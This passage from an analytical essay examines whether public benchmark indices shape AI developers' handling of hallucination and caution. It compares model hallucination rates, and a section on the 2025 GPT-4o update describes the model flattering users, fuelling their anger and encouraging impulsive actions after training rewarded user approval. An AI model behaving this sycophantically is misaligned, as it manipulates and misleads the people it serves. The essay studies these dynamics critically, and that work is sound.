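Hallucination rates were already changing a lot before they were included in the index. OpenAI's fell by 31 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and rose by 29 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, both before January 2026. A 40-point drop is therefore less remarkable than it looks.

A model's reasoning setting can affect its results nearly as much as the choice of model. In the March results, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 80% at its highest reasoning setting and 61% at medium, but reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 75% to 60%. Comparing models at each company's highest setting doesn't solve the problem, because that setting can change between versions.

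The timing also makes a simple causal explanation doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 came out only weeks after the index changed. A company can adjust the last stages of training in that time, but the main work on those models had probably begun before the change. The developers could have been responding to AA-Omniscience itself, which appeared in November 2025, or to OpenAI's article on hallucinations from two months earlier, or they may simply have been working on a problem that users had complained about for years.

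Product strategy could explain some of the differences between companies. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, so Anthropic preferred caution before the index rewarded it. A company that sells to law firms or hospitals has more reason to prevent invented facts than one whose customers mainly write code and can test the results. But the companies' markets overlap heavily, and without their sales data or plans this explanation remains a guess.

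Training methods are another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can make a model overconfident, as Damani and colleagues found with a small model. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 mainly on tasks with checkable answers, it could have become both more knowledgeable and more willing to guess without anyone choosing that combination. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether this happened.

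The index's formula may have contributed to the divergence. In January, accuracy and avoiding hallucinations had equal weight, so a developer could raise its score by improving either. GPT-5.5's extra accuracy over GPT-5.2 added about 0.8 points and its higher hallucination rate subtracted about 0.4, so the upgrade still raised the score. This fits Raman and colleagues' theory that developers with different strengths can respond differently to the same score.

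Later changes don't fit the incentive explanation well. From June 2026, accuracy counted twice as much as avoiding hallucinations, which should have encouraged guessing. Claude Fable 5.1 did hallucinate more than Fable 5. But OpenAI's hallucination rate dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which by September had the highest Net Score on the test, at 44, according to Jackson and colleagues. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4%. Developers may have been responding late to the January change, or to something else.

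The before-and-after comparison also has no control group, since every major developer faced the same index at the same time. Other factual tests could serve as a partial control. If developers were tuning for the index, hallucination rates should have fallen more on AA-Omniscience than on a similar test that the index doesn't include. A fall of the same size on both would suggest a broader effort to make models decline questions they can't answer correctly.

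### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

One case gives much more direct evidence that scores can affect a release, although the scores were mostly private. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

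OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. The company trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how a model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

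Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

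The effort model describes part of this well. Training gave more weight to user approval, which the company could easily measure, and the AI model got worse at resisting sycophancy, which the release tests didn't measure. Like abstention and refusal, resisting sycophancy requires a model to disappoint a user. If a developer relied heavily on user ratings, people's dislike of "I don't know" could distort training in the same way.

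OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only imperfectly and user comparisons were favorable. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early. In effect, good results elsewhere would no longer offset a serious problem of this kind, although people would still have to judge when a problem was serious enough to stop a release.

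OpenAI wrote this account after public criticism, and it leaves out the reward weights and the test results. But OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers, so the basic sequence is credible.

### How much public scores matter

The GPT-4o case also supports the main objection to worrying about leaderboards. OpenAI overrode its testers because of results from its own tests and users, not a public ranking. Large developers have far more private data than any leaderboard operator, and a composite score published after a release may come too late to influence it.

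Revenue and liability could influence developers more than these scores do. A company that loses a large customer over an invented fact has a stronger reason to act than one that loses half a point on an index. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had to pay rather than a model developer, but businesses that face this risk can demand more cautious models from their suppliers.

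Companies sometimes accept a lower score for the sake of safety. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that greatly lowered its GPQA Diamond score when refusals counted as failures. The usual published scores relied on a fallback model, so Anthropic gave up less than that drop suggests.

A calculation shows how much this objection could matter. Suppose public scores account for 20% of what a developer cares about, and customers, legal risk and private tests account for the other 80%. If the public score gives caution 5% of the weight and the other considerations give it 30%, its overall weight is

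0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

Doubling the weight on caution in the public score raises the developer's total weight on caution to 26%. With the square-root returns from the earlier example, caution's share of effort rises from 10% to 11%. If the developer cared only about the public score, the same change would quadruple caution's share, from 0.3% to 1.2%.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much public scores and revenue each influence what they build, and the balance probably differs between companies. A new developer with few customers may need a high ranking to get noticed, while an established one can rely on its existing business. The two influences are also hard to separate. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the usage they measured on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Customers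 may be following the rankings, or they may be choosing highly ranked models simply because those models are good.
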